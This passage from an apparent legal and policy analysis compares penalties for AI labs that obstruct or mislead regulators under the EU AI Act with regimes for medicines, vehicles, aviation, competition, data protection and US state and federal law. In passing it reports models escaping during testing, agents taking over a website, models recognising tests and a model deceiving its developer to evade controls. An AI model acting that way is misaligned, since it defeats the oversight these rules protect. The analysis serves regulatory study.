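| Any ground in Article 101 | €600 million | €15 million |
| Refusing a decision about an AI system | €600 million | €1.5 million |
| Giving false information about an AI system | €200 million | €500,000 |
| Daily payment in a case about an AI system | €2.74 million | €6,849 |

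Under Article 101, the small lab's maximum fine is €15 million, which is 30% of its annual sales. The lower limits for smaller companies apply only to the lab's AI systems, and only if the lab meets the EU's definition of a small mid-cap or of a small or medium-sized company, which must have fewer than 250 employees.

Proportionality is therefore the small lab's main protection in a case about its model. A €15 million fine for one late reply would be very hard to defend. If the lab were fined the same share of its turnover as EPH, it would pay about €125,000.

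The daily payment is 5% of average daily turnover:

€20 billion ÷ 365 × 5% ≈ €2.74 million

At that rate, the payments reach 1% of annual turnover after 73 days and 3% after 219. Those periods are the same for every company, because the daily payment is itself a share of turnover. The payments do not stop at 3%, so after a full year the example lab would owe €1 billion.

### Which year and whose turnover

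Article 101 uses turnover in "the preceding financial year" without specifying what that year precedes. In competition cases, this normally means the year before the decision. On that reading, a fast-growing lab has a financial reason not to drag out its case. If its turnover was €5 billion when it misled the Commission and €20 billion in the year before the decision, its maximum fine would rise from €150 million to €600 million.

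The Act is also unclear about whether the ceiling on a fine depends on a company's own turnover or that of its whole corporate group. Suppose the example lab belongs to a group with turnover of €100 billion. The ceiling is €600 million if only the lab's sales count, and €3 billion if the whole group's sales do.

Article 101 refers to the turnover of "providers", while Article 99 refers to that of an "undertaking", which can include the whole group. In a February 2025 judgment about the Danish furniture chain ILVA, the Court of Justice held that the maximum fine under EU data protection law depends on the turnover of the undertaking. But that law uses the word "undertaking" and its preamble refers to competition law, while Article 101 does neither.

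The Commission can argue that counting only the provider's turnover would let a group reduce its maximum fine to €15 million by making a subsidiary with few sales the provider of its most powerful model. This is a serious gap, but the wording of Article 101 favours that reading, and courts are reluctant to stretch a penalty beyond its wording. The Commission might still be able to fine the parent if the parent had the model developed and marketed it under its own name, because the parent would then be the provider. Even if the maximum depends only on the subsidiary's turnover, the Commission could cite the group's wealth as a reason to set the fine near that maximum. Until a court decides, a lab that belongs to a group should plan for a maximum based on the whole group's turnover.

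### Two fines for one course of conduct

The Commission can fine a lab both for skipping its safety tests, which is a substantive infringement, and for then sending made-up results, which is a procedural one. Article 50 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids punishing anyone twice for the same offence, and the EU courts decide whether an offence is the same by comparing the facts. Here the facts are different because the lab failed to run the tests before release and lied about them months later.

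The facts are harder to separate if the lab leaves the bad trials out of its technical documentation and then sends that documentation in reply to a request. The incomplete documentation may breach Article 53, and sending it may be a procedural infringement. The lab would argue that it made only one omission, while the Commission would argue that keeping an incomplete record and misleading a regulator with it are different acts.

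The Commission can reduce this risk by dealing with both infringements in one decision. It did so in a merger case against the salmon producer Marine Harvest, which had bought a rival without notifying the purchase or waiting for approval. The company received two fines of €10 million each for what it saw as the same conduct. The Court of Justice upheld both fines in 2020 because the ban on double punishment prevents a second case after a final decision, and the Commission had made only one decision. The combined fine must still be proportionate.

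Separate cases are riskier. In a 2022 case about the Belgian postal company bpost, the Court of Justice accepted that two authorities may punish the same facts under different laws if the laws have different aims, companies can foresee both penalties, and the authorities coordinate their cases and keep the total in proportion to the offence. A data protection authority might meet these conditions if it fined the example lab for a leak that the Commission was also investigating. The Commission would find it harder to justify separate fines under Articles 101 and 75c for the same false answer, since both articles belong to the AI Act and largely serve the same aims.

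If the Commission reopens a case, the lab might also invoke the ban on double jeopardy. That argument would be weak if the Commission had closed the case because the lab lied, since European human rights law allows a case to be reopened when new facts emerge.

It is less certain whether fines for two infringements can total more than 3% of turnover. Article 101 allows "fines not exceeding" 3% when the Commission finds an infringement on any of the grounds it lists. The cap could apply to each infringement, which would allow fines of up to €1.2 billion for two by the example lab, or to the decision as a whole. Under EU merger law, which uses similar wording, the Commission fined Facebook separately for two infringements. But the two fines together were below that law's 1% ceiling, so the case does not settle the question.

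Separate ceilings make more sense. Under a single ceiling, a lab that already expected to be fined the full €600 million for its breach could lie about it at no extra cost. Honesty might still be cheaper for a lab less certain of being caught. In the earlier example, a lab that conceals the evidence has a 10% chance of a fine for the breach and an 80% chance of a fine for the concealment. If those chances are independent, it has an 82% chance of paying €600 million, for an expected cost of €492 million, compared with €300 million if it cooperates.

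### Going to court

A company can challenge a fine in the General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Article 101 gives the judges "unlimited jurisdiction" over the fine, which means they can cancel, reduce or increase it. Increases are rare, but in 2007 the EU's lower court used the same kind of power to slightly raise a cartel fine on the chemicals company BASF.

A lab should therefore be careful about appealing a low fine just because it seems slightly too high. If the Commission had fined the example lab €30 million for hiding a dangerous ability, judges hearing an appeal could compare that sum with the €600 million maximum.

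Suing does not suspend the duty to pay. In competition cases, the Commission usually accepts a bank guarantee instead of payment until the courts have ruled, but a lab that wants to avoid both must ask the court's president for interim relief.

A lab that gets a fine annulled may be fined again, because the limitation period stops running while the case is in court. If the Commission imposed the fine four years after its last investigative step and the court annulled it because the lab had not seen an important document, the Commission would still have about a year to correct the mistake and adopt a new decision, unless it had reached the ten-year limit.

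### Cases about AI systems

The AI Office follows a similar procedure when it investigates an AI system, but its preliminary findings must also explain which measures the Office is considering or expects the company to take, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's text of Article 75c. If the Office then finds an infringement, it can fine the company and order it to correct the problem within a set period.

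The minimum time to reply is shorter under Article 75d, which applies the EU's general rules on market surveillance and so guarantees at least ten working days. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75d*, the Office must also publish its decisions, naming the company and any penalty. Article 101 does not require the Commission to publish its fines on model providers, and it requires the Commission to inform the AI Board only "as appropriate".

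The draft rules of 12 October 2026 would add detail on evidence and time limits for AI systems. Rijo reports that the draft lists six investigative steps that restart the five-year period, while the rules for models give four examples. The draft has the same ten-year limit and also allows only outside advisers full access to the file. It does not cover model evaluations.

The consultation closed on 9 November. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supported the draft but asked for stronger protection for outsiders who give the Commission information, and for equal treatment on time limits. It still described the rules as a draft on 19 November, and the Commission had apparently not adopted them by early December. Until it does, a company could argue that nothing restarts the five-year period in these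 cases, because Article 75c makes any restart subject to the new rules. That argument has little practical value for now, because the Office's powers are only a few months old.

### Enforcement so far

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not fined a model provider under Article 101 or announced a formal case. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic formally and could begin that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the report and the Commission's response that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies.

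Bloomberg's sources said that the escapes during testing could count as a failure of risk assessment, even though the Act exempts research. That would be a substantive infringement, so the first cases may not involve obstruction unless the Commission finds that one of the replies was false or incomplete. An obstruction case might be easier to win, because the Commission could show that it was entitled to ask about the escapes without proving that the Act's safety duties applied to the tests.

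The Commission is also examining a later incident, in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters in September that it had received an incident report and remained "in very close contact with the company", according to *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site*, an AFP report carried by Deccan Chronicle. Such incident reports matter for later fining cases because the Commission can compare them with the company's answers to its requests.

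Staffing may limit how many cases the Commission can run. Pisonero Hernández puts the whole AI Office at 140 staff, fewer than the 160 that Pour Demain recommends for general-purpose models alone. Enforcement is only part of the Office's work. Uuk reports that its briefing to the AI Act's Advisory Forum on 16 November also covered innovation, child protection and cybersecurity.

A fining case also creates a lot of unavoidable work for the Commission. Before it discloses confidential material to the accused company, it must weigh each document's importance to the defence against the harm of disclosing it. If a lab has sent two million documents, preparing the file alone could occupy a small team for months. The regulation lets the Commission use redacted copies to avoid a disproportionate burden, but somebody still has to prepare and check them. The Office will probably choose a few strong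 cases and settle many smaller problems informally.

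## How other regulators punish non-cooperation

The Commission has not yet fined a model provider, so the best evidence of how penalties for obstruction work comes from older laws. Product safety regulators most resemble the AI Office, because they too must judge a technical product largely from the maker's own tests.

### Medicines in the United States

If a drug factory's owner "delays, denies, or limits" an inspection or refuses to let inspectors in, US law treats the factory's drugs as adulterated, the same legal category as contaminated drugs. This applies even if the drugs are pure. Congress adopted the rule for drugs in 2012 and extended it to medical devices in 2017, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance document *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024). The rule was still in the US Code in April 2026, according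 to a summary on the website PolicyRisk.

A company may not sell an adulterated drug across state lines. The FDA can ask a court to order the drug's seizure and can stop imports of it at the border. A company that sells $2 billion of one drug a year would lose about $167 million in sales for each month the drug was off the market. That loss has no cap, so the company cannot treat obstruction as an expense with a known maximum.

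Obstruction is also a crime in itself. U.S. federal law lets FDA officers enter factories at reasonable times and inspect them within reasonable limits, and it prohibits refusing them entry or access to required records. A first offence can bring up to a year in prison even without intent, or up to three years if the offender meant to defraud or mislead.

The FDA can request records before an inspection or instead of one. If a drug company ignores the request or produces the records late without a reasonable explanation, the FDA may treat that as delaying an inspection, which can make the company's drug unlawful to sell.

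The FDA's guidance gives examples of disguised refusals, such as leaving an inspector in a conference room without the necessary documents or staff. It also gives examples of explanations that the FDA may accept:

- the inspector must first put on protective clothing to enter a sterile area;
- the records need translating into English;
- the inspector has asked for so many records that the company needs more time to compile them.

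Congress required the FDA to write its guidance, which gives an honest company a fair idea of what counts as obstruction. The guidance does not bind the FDA, and a company with a good explanation may still have broken another rule. The AI Act does not require the Commission to publish anything similar about model evaluations, although labs and testers would both benefit from knowing in advance whether, for example, a particular rate limit counts as denying access.

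### Medicines in the European Union

EU medicines law sets much lower fines for obstruction than for breaches of the duties being investigated. Under *Commission Regulation (EC) No 658/2007* (2007), a company that fails in those duties, for example by not reporting side effects, can be fined up to 5% of its EU turnover. The maximum is 0.5% if it ignores a request for information during an inquiry or gives a false or misleading answer.

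Suppose a drug maker has the same €20 billion turnover as the example lab, with €5 billion of it in the EU. It could be fined up to €250 million for the breach and up to €25 million for the obstruction. With the probabilities used earlier for the lab, hiding the evidence would reduce its expected fines from €125 million to €45 million.

Daily payments would do little to persuade the company to respond. For continued silence, they cannot exceed 0.5% of average daily EU turnover, or about €68,000 a day, so a year of silence would add up to about €25 million. The Commission can increase the fine for the breach because of obstruction, but it must first prove the breach, and the total cannot exceed 5%.

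The low ceiling does not cover every refusal. Companies must also give the European Medicines Agency, on request, data showing that a medicine's benefits still outweigh its risks. The regulation puts this duty under the 5% ceiling, at least where the failure is serious enough to concern the EU as a whole. A company can therefore face a maximum fine ten times as high for ignoring a routine safety question as for ignoring a question in a formal inquiry. This makes some sense, because a regulator that cannot get routine safety data may never learn that it should open an inquiry.

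Drug makers also have some procedural rights that model providers lack. They get at least four weeks to answer each request and can insist on an oral hearing. The regulation expressly recognises their right not to admit an infringement. The Commission has three years to fine them for obstruction, compared with five for a breach.

There is little experience of how these rules work in practice. Covington's *The New EU Rules on Financial Penalties for Pharma Companies* (2019) identified only one infringement procedure since the regulation was adopted in 2007. A likely reason is that the authorities have a stronger sanction, since they can refuse or withdraw the authorisation a company needs to sell a medicine if its data are unconvincing.

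The EU has just replaced its main pharmaceutical legislation with Regulation 2026/2648, which enters into force on 23 December 2026 and mostly applies from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from the paediatric research network EPTRI. The February 2026 compromise text from the Council of the European Union (2026) kept the 5% ceiling but contained no separate ceiling for non-cooperation. It left the 2007 regulation in force until the EU repeals it, so the 0.5% ceiling should remain in force for now.

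The Council's text would also let the Commission fine a parent company that had decisive influence over the company holding the authorisation. Article 101 of the AI Act has no such rule, which is one reason it is unclear whose turnover counts when a lab belongs to a larger group.

### Vehicles in the European Union

EU vehicle law leaves most penalties to national governments. The consolidated text of Regulation 2018/858 (European Union, 2024) requires every member state to penalise manufacturers that make false declarations, falsify test results, withhold data that could lead to a recall or refuse access to information. It does not set the amounts, so the penalty for the same refusal may be far higher in one country than in another.

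The Commission can impose fines of its own, up to €30,000 for each vehicle that breaks the rules, or €3 billion for 100,000 cars. But it can impose these fines only for defects in the vehicles, and not on a manufacturer merely for withholding data.

This matters less for cars than it would for AI models, because regulators can find many defects without the manufacturer's help. Autovista24's *New EU regulation on vehicle type approval and checks comes into effect* explains that the Commission can check vehicles in a laboratory or on the road. Regulators can also buy access to a released AI model, but they can't learn from the customer version what the model can do without its filters.

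The regulation also covers products that perform better in tests than in real use. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted installing software in its diesel cars that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution during it. Member states must now penalise manufacturers that use "manipulation devices or manipulation strategies" to make a vehicle appear compliant.

The AI Act has no such rule for models. Copying this one would achieve little, because Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. It would be more useful to require labs to look for this behaviour and report what they find.

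### The Cruise robotaxi

In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car hit her and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet, according to the American Association for Justice's *NHTSA, automated driving systems manufacturer Cruise agree to consent order* (2024). At the time, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, required companies to report such crashes within a day of learning of them.

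Cruise reported the crash but left out the dragging. NHTSA said that several of the company's reports were incomplete. The omission led to sanctions from several authorities:

| Authority | Conduct it punished | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million, regular reports on operations and quarterly meetings |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Not giving it a full account of the crash | $112,500 |
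| Federal prosecutors | A false record meant to influence NHTSA's investigation | $500,000 and a three-year agreement |

Insurance Journal's *Cruise Gets More Oversight After California Robotaxi Dragging Incident* (2024) sets out the terms of the NHTSA settlement. The prosecutors' case was the most serious because Cruise admitted to submitting a false report, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The two sides settled it with a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but later drop it if the company keeps its promises. Officials gave Cruise credit for its later internal investigation and cooperation, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*.

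The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Cruise's staff tried to show officials a video of the whole crash instead of describing it. Internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing the end clearly, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging.

An AI lab could easily make the same mistake by including its bad trials in a large set of files without mentioning them in the covering letter. It should describe its worst result plainly at the start of its answer.

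The three payments came to about $2.1 million, or roughly 0.001% of General Motors' 2023 turnover of $172 billion. Losing permission to operate hurt Cruise much more. California's Department of Motor Vehicles took away its driverless permits after the crash, and the company suspended its driverless cars nationwide, according to an Associated Press report by Chapman (2024). The department said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, though it blamed the cost and growing competition.

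NHTSA could have fined Cruise far more. US vehicle law caps fines for refusing information at $105 million for a related series of violations, before adjustment for inflation, which is the same cap as for most safety violations. But a company that knowingly submits false information after certifying it as accurate faces a separate cap of only $1 million. EU law has a similar flaw for AI systems, because the fine for lying can be lower than the fine for refusing. In the United States, prosecutors can make up for this by bringing criminal charges, as they did against Cruise.

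### Aircraft and other products

The Commission can fine a company that holds a certificate from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, such as an aircraft manufacturer, up to 4% of turnover for breaching safety rules. Detailed rules from 2012 cap fines for obstructing an inquiry at 0.5%. As with medicines, losing the certificate is a greater threat to the company than a fine.

Under the rules for airlines, if an airline denies inspectors access to its premises after two written requests, the authority must record a "level 1" finding, the most serious kind. It must then immediately prohibit or limit the airline's activities and, if appropriate, suspend or revoke its certificate. Falsifying documents to obtain a certificate is also a level 1 finding.

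The second request protects an airline that mislaid the first one and leaves an airline that ignores both with few excuses. The AI Office could adopt the same practice without a change in the law, although it should not wait as long when a lab is likely to delete evidence.

The Market Surveillance Regulation (2019/1020) covers many other products, from toys to machinery. National authorities can demand technical documents and access to software inside a product, and can enter business premises without notice. They can also buy samples under a false identity and take them apart. Each country sets its own penalties.

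Buying samples secretly could work for AI too. If testers used an ordinary customer account, the lab would not know which requests came from the Office, so it could not give the testers a safer version of the model. The testers could compare the results with those from their official access. The Office could ask the lab to explain any large difference, though a difference would not prove that the lab had cheated, since the two versions might have different filters.

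### Competition and online platforms

EU competition law caps fines at 1% of worldwide turnover for obstruction and 10% for a cartel or an abuse of market power. The 1% cap covers false answers and broken seals, as in the E.ON case. The Commission can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

The most relevant recent case for an AI lab involves deleted messages. In March 2023 the Commission inspected International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF), which makes ingredients for perfumes and food. A senior employee who knew about the inspection deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor. The inspectors noticed, and IFF admitted the deletion and helped recover the messages.

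The Commission set the fine at 0.3% of IFF's turnover and halved it for cooperation, leaving €15.9 million. IFF had to pay even though one person had deleted the evidence and the Commission recovered it. If an engineer at the example lab deleted a chat about the bad trials after the lab received a request, the lab could expect to be fined too. A fine of 0.3% of its turnover would be €30 million.

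The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology companies, has the same 1% and 10% ceilings, but the 10% ceiling rises to 20% for some repeated breaches. The Digital Services Act (DSA) caps fines at 1% for obstruction and 6% for breaches. Both acts allow daily penalties of up to 5%.

The DSA also lets the Commission order a very large platform to give access to its databases and algorithms. This is probably the closest EU equivalent to a model evaluation, but the fine for refusing is capped at 1%, a third of the AI Act's cap for refusing an evaluation.

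Yet the DSA punishes denying access to researchers much more heavily. Very large platforms must let independent researchers use certain data, and because this is a substantive duty, fines for breaching it can reach 6%. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers. If EU legislators ever made embedded evaluators compulsory at AI labs, they would have to decide whether shutting evaluators out was a substantive or procedural infringement.

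### Personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets two maximum fines for obstruction. A company that denies a data protection authority access to information or premises faces a top-tier fine of up to 4% of turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. Breaching the general duty to cooperate falls under the lower tier, which has a maximum of 2% or €10 million.

Poor data security is also in the lower tier. If a company with €20 billion in turnover failed to secure its users' data properly and then refused to let the authority investigate, its maximum fine would be €400 million for the poor security and €800 million for the refusal. A company therefore has much less incentive to conceal a lower-tier breach under these rules than to conceal a breach under the DSA.

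A high maximum fine does not help if the authority cannot collect the money. In 2022 the French authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company with no office in the EU, €20 million. It found that Clearview had processed people's data unlawfully and had failed to cooperate, answering only part of a questionnaire and ignoring a formal notice. In 2023 it ordered the company to pay another €5.2 million for failing to show that it had obeyed the first decision. The Commission is in a better position against most frontier labs because they have European customers and revenue they would not want to lose.

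### Ofcom and the UK's online platforms

The UK's Online Safety Act sets the same maximum fine for ignoring a demand for information as for a safety failure. In either case, Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a platform up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher. Individuals can also go to prison for up to two years for some information offences, including a senior manager whom the company has named as responsible for its answer.

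Ofcom's fines have been far below these ceilings. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring requests for information, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. 4chan refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in a US court. A fine of £100 a day is unlikely to persuade anyone who has decided not to cooperate. Ofcom can also ask a British court to order internet providers to block a site, which is a more credible threat to a company with no assets in the UK.

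Ofcom fined two other companies for wrong answers under an earlier law on video platforms. TikTok paid £1.875 million in 2024 for giving inaccurate data about how many families used its parental controls, which Ofcom had wanted for a child safety report. Fenix, which runs OnlyFans, paid £1.05 million in 2025. It had told Ofcom that its age-checking software required further proof of age from anyone who looked younger than 23, but the threshold was actually set at 20.

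The Fenix case is a useful warning for AI labs because Ofcom fined Fenix even though the company found and reported the error itself. Ofcom reduced the fine by 30% because Fenix accepted the findings and settled. Before a lab tells the AI Office that a filter blocks a certain kind of request, it should check the filter's current setting, because older documents may be out of date.

### What carries over to AI models

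Most of these laws punish obstruction much less severely than the breach it might hide. The maximum fine for the breach is ten times the maximum for obstruction in competition law and in medicines inquiries, eight times in aviation and six times under the DSA. In the earlier example, the fine for concealment had to be more than half the fine for the breach to deter the lab. By that measure, none of these obstruction fines alone would deter a guilty company.

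Regulators in those fields have other ways to get evidence. Competition officials can search a company's offices, and cartel members often confess in return for immunity. Medicines and aviation authorities can withhold permission. In a case about a model, the Commission cannot search premises or withdraw a licence, so it relies more on fines. This is a good reason for the AI Act to set the same maximum fine for obstruction as for other breaches by model providers, although doing so is unusual. Ofcom's record suggests that a high maximum for obstruction need not lead to high fines for minor failures.

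A stronger option would be to copy the US rule on adulterated drugs and ban the sale of any model whose provider blocks an evaluation. A provider losing sales every day would have little reason to stall. But the ban would also hurt customers, including hospitals and companies that had built products on the model. The FDA faces the same problem with medicines, and sometimes allows imports from a factory with violations to avoid a shortage. A ban would not work on a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

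It would be better to hold back only the provider's next model until the testers finish with the current one. Existing customers would keep their service, while the provider would still lose money for each week of delay. At present, refusing an evaluation does not automatically delay the next model. Legislators would need to limit the rule to clear refusals, because a dispute over a rate limit should not block a release for months.

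An AI lab can also change a model faster than a drug manufacturer can change its factory. Inspectors who reach a drug factory two weeks late will usually find the same machines, and US manufacturers must keep reserve samples of each batch, generally until a year after its expiry date. A lab can replace a model in an afternoon and delete the old version, and then nobody can test what customers were using on the day of an incident.

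Reserve samples would suit AI even better than medicines, because a stored model does not decay and an exact copy behaves like the original if it runs on the same software. The EU could require labs to keep every released version of a model, with its filters and system instructions, for a fixed period. Storing a copy with 1 terabyte of weights would cost little compared with training the model, although the lab would also have to protect each copy from theft. The AI Office has no express power to order labs to keep these copies.

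### The regimes compared

The percentages are of annual worldwide turnover unless the table states otherwise. "National law" means that the answer differs between EU countries.

| Regime | What companies must supply | Can officials enter or test? | Maximum for obstruction | Maximum for the breach | Daily payments | Criminal liability for obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medicines | Records the FDA may inspect | Enter, inspect and take samples | No turnover ceiling, and the company may not sell the drug | No turnover ceiling, and the company may not sell an adulterated drug | No equivalent | Up to 1 year in prison, or 3 with intent to mislead |
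| EU medicines | Documents and explanations | National inspectors can enter | 0.5% of EU turnover in an inquiry, but 5% for some routine requests | 5% of EU turnover | 0.5% of daily EU turnover for obstruction, 2.5% for a breach | National law |
| EU vehicles | Test results, and data relevant to approval or recall | Test vehicles | National law | National law, or €30,000 per vehicle from the Commission | National law | National law |
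| US vehicles | Crash reports and safety records | Inspect vehicles and premises | $105 million before inflation, with a lower ceiling for some false reports | $105 million before inflation | Fines can build up daily | Yes, for false records |
| EU aviation | Documents and explanations | Enter and inspect | 0.5%, and possible loss of the certificate | 4%, and possible loss of the certificate | Up to 2.5% of daily turnover | National law |
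| EU general products | Technical documents and access to software | Enter, buy samples and take them apart | National law | National law | National law | National law |
| Competition | Documents and factual answers | Enter, copy and seal | 1% | 10% | 5% of daily turnover | None under the EU regulation |
| Digital Markets Act | Information and access to algorithms | Enter and inspect | 1% | 10%, or 20% for some repeat breaches | 5% of daily turnover | None in the act |
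| Digital Services Act | Information and access to algorithms | Enter and inspect | 1% | 6% | 5% of daily turnover | None in the act |
| GDPR | Information and access to personal data | Enter, under national procedures | 4% or €20 million for denied access | 2% or 4%, depending on the duty | National law | National law |
| UK Online Safety Act | Information that Ofcom demands | Enter, inspect and audit | 10% or £18 million | 10% or £18 million | Yes | Up to 2 years in prison |
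| AI Act, models | Documents, information and access to the model | Test, but not enter | 3% or €15 million | 3% or €15 million | No clear power | None in the act |

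## What United States law punishes

No US federal law requires AI developers in general to answer a safety regulator's questions or let the regulator test their models. Three states have laws on frontier AI, but these mainly require developers to publish and report information. Older federal laws that do not mention AI make it a crime to lie to federal officials or destroy evidence.

### The three state laws

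California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). They cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of their duties fall on "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The example lab is a large developer if its model was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

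The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

New York's law (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law. Illinois also allows 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that Illinois, unlike the other two states, requires annual independent audits. These begin in 2028.

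| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or misleading statements | Punished | Punished | Punished |
| Failing to publish or send a required document | Punished | Punished | Punished |
| Failing to report an incident | Punished | Punished | Punished |
| Obstructing an auditor | No compulsory audits | No compulsory audits | No separate offence, but a penalty for not having the required audit |
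| Power to demand access to a model | None | None | None |
| Who enforces | Attorney general, in court | Attorney general, in court | Attorney general, in court |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The penalty for missing documents covers only documents that the law requires every large developer to produce. None of the three laws lets an official demand the logs of the example lab's cyberattack tests. In New York and Illinois, the lab must name a contact person to receive official inquiries, but neither law expressly requires it to answer them. New York's office can add reporting requirements through new rules, and the penalty would probably apply if the lab failed to send a document those rules required.

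New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement of their owners, addresses and contacts. The agency in charge can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day the statement is missing or contains uncorrected false information. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, a negligible amount for the example lab.

### Misleading statements about risk

All three states forbid developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. The ban covers public statements as well as replies to a regulator, so the example lab could breach it by publishing only its good trial results.

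The ban does not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. A lab that honestly believed its summary but never asked its security team for results might fail the second condition.

Small developers must also obey the ban on false statements, but these laws penalize only large developers. The ban covers only models above the 10^26 threshold, so it may not cover a false statement about a smaller but equally dangerous model. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions.

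Developers must report incidents, but most of the definition of an incident requires death, injury or catastrophic harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage). A model breaking into another company's servers during a test would often not qualify. Such a break-in could qualify without causing harm if the model had deceived its own developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

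California's legislators weakened the bill before passing it. They narrowed some incident categories to cases of actual harm, added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly's analysis.

The maximum penalty is the same for lying as for other breaches, but it is very low. One million dollars is about 0.005% of the example lab's turnover, if a dollar is roughly equal to a euro. If honestly reporting the bad trials would delay a launch and cost $50 million in sales, a $1 million penalty would not deter the lab from lying, even if the lab were certain to be penalized. The attorney general could allege several violations, but the laws do not specify whether one misleading claim repeated in ten documents counts once or ten times.

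A dishonest lab may be at greater risk from employees who report it than from the penalty. California and Illinois forbid developers to retaliate when staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents report a violation to the attorney general. New York's act contains no such protection, although other laws may provide it.

### Blocking an auditor in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to give its auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid copying or note-taking.

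Suppose in 2028 the example lab shows its auditor everything except the records of the bad trials. Illinois has no offence of obstructing an auditor, so the attorney general would have to argue that the lab failed to have an audit "as required". The lab would reply that an audit took place, but the attorney general has the better argument, because the subsection that requires the audit also requires access. If the lab lied to the auditor about the trials, the ban on misleading statements would also cover the lie.

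The auditor must describe the information it reviewed and any material departure from the requirements, so its report should contain evidence of a blocked audit. The lab must publish the report within 30 days, but it may redact trade secrets and security information, and even the attorney general is entitled only to the redacted version. Redacting a passage merely because it is embarrassing would be another violation.

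The auditor, a private firm that checks compliance, might argue that it needs to run the model to do so, but the act does not mention testing models and gives state officials no right to test them.

### Federal crimes of lying and obstruction

Three sections of the federal criminal code matter most:

| Offence | Conduct | Usual maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| False statements (18 USC 1001) | Knowingly and wilfully lying about something material to a federal matter, or concealing it by a scheme | 5 years |
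| Obstructing proceedings (18 USC 1505) | Corruptly obstructing a pending agency proceeding or congressional inquiry, or evading certain antitrust demands | 5 years |
| Falsifying records (18 USC 1519) | Altering, hiding or destroying records to obstruct a federal matter | 20 years |

A company can be guilty of a crime its employees commit while doing their jobs if they meant at least partly to benefit the company. It usually faces a fine of up to $500,000 for each offence, or twice the gain or loss the offence caused. The robotaxi company Cruise paid $500,000 over its false crash report. Employees can also go to prison, so individuals have more to fear from these laws than from anything in the AI Act.

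Section 1001 does not require an oath or a formal demand. In *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), a man falsely told the FBI that his wife had been kidnapped and the Secret Service that she was plotting to kill the president. She had left him, and he wanted the agencies to find her. The Supreme Court held that the law covered his lies because both agencies had authority to investigate such reports.

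A false answer can therefore be a crime even when the conduct it conceals is lawful. Suppose federal officials invite the example lab to a voluntary meeting and ask whether its model ever gave real help with a cyberattack in testing. It did in some tests, but the lab broke no federal law by releasing the model after fixing the problem. If the lab's head of safety knows about those tests and answers "never", the answer may be a crime, provided it could influence what the officials do.

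The case of the businesswoman Martha Stewart is the best-known example of a conviction for lying to investigators without proof of the suspected offence. In 2004 a jury convicted her of conspiracy, obstruction and false statements over a sale of shares, and her sentence included five months in prison. Prosecutors never charged her with insider trading, so the jury did not have to decide whether the sale was lawful. The Securities and Exchange Commission did bring a civil insider trading case, which she later settled.

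The lab's possible answers at the voluntary meeting would have quite different consequences:

| What the lab does | Likely position under federal criminal law |
|---|---|
| Declines to answer | No offence |
| Says "never" after an honest mistake | No offence, because it did not lie knowingly |
| Says "never" when the speaker knows about the bad trials | False statement |
| Describes only the good trials, without claiming that there were no others | Uncertain |
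| Deletes the bad trials from the logs before sending them | Falsifying records, and probably a false statement |

The fourth answer is uncertain because US criminal law is often less likely than EU law to punish statements that mislead without being false. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a literally true but misleading answer is not perjury, and many lower courts apply similar reasoning to section 1001. Concealment can also be an offence under that section, but prosecutors generally must show that the company had a legal duty to disclose what it hid.

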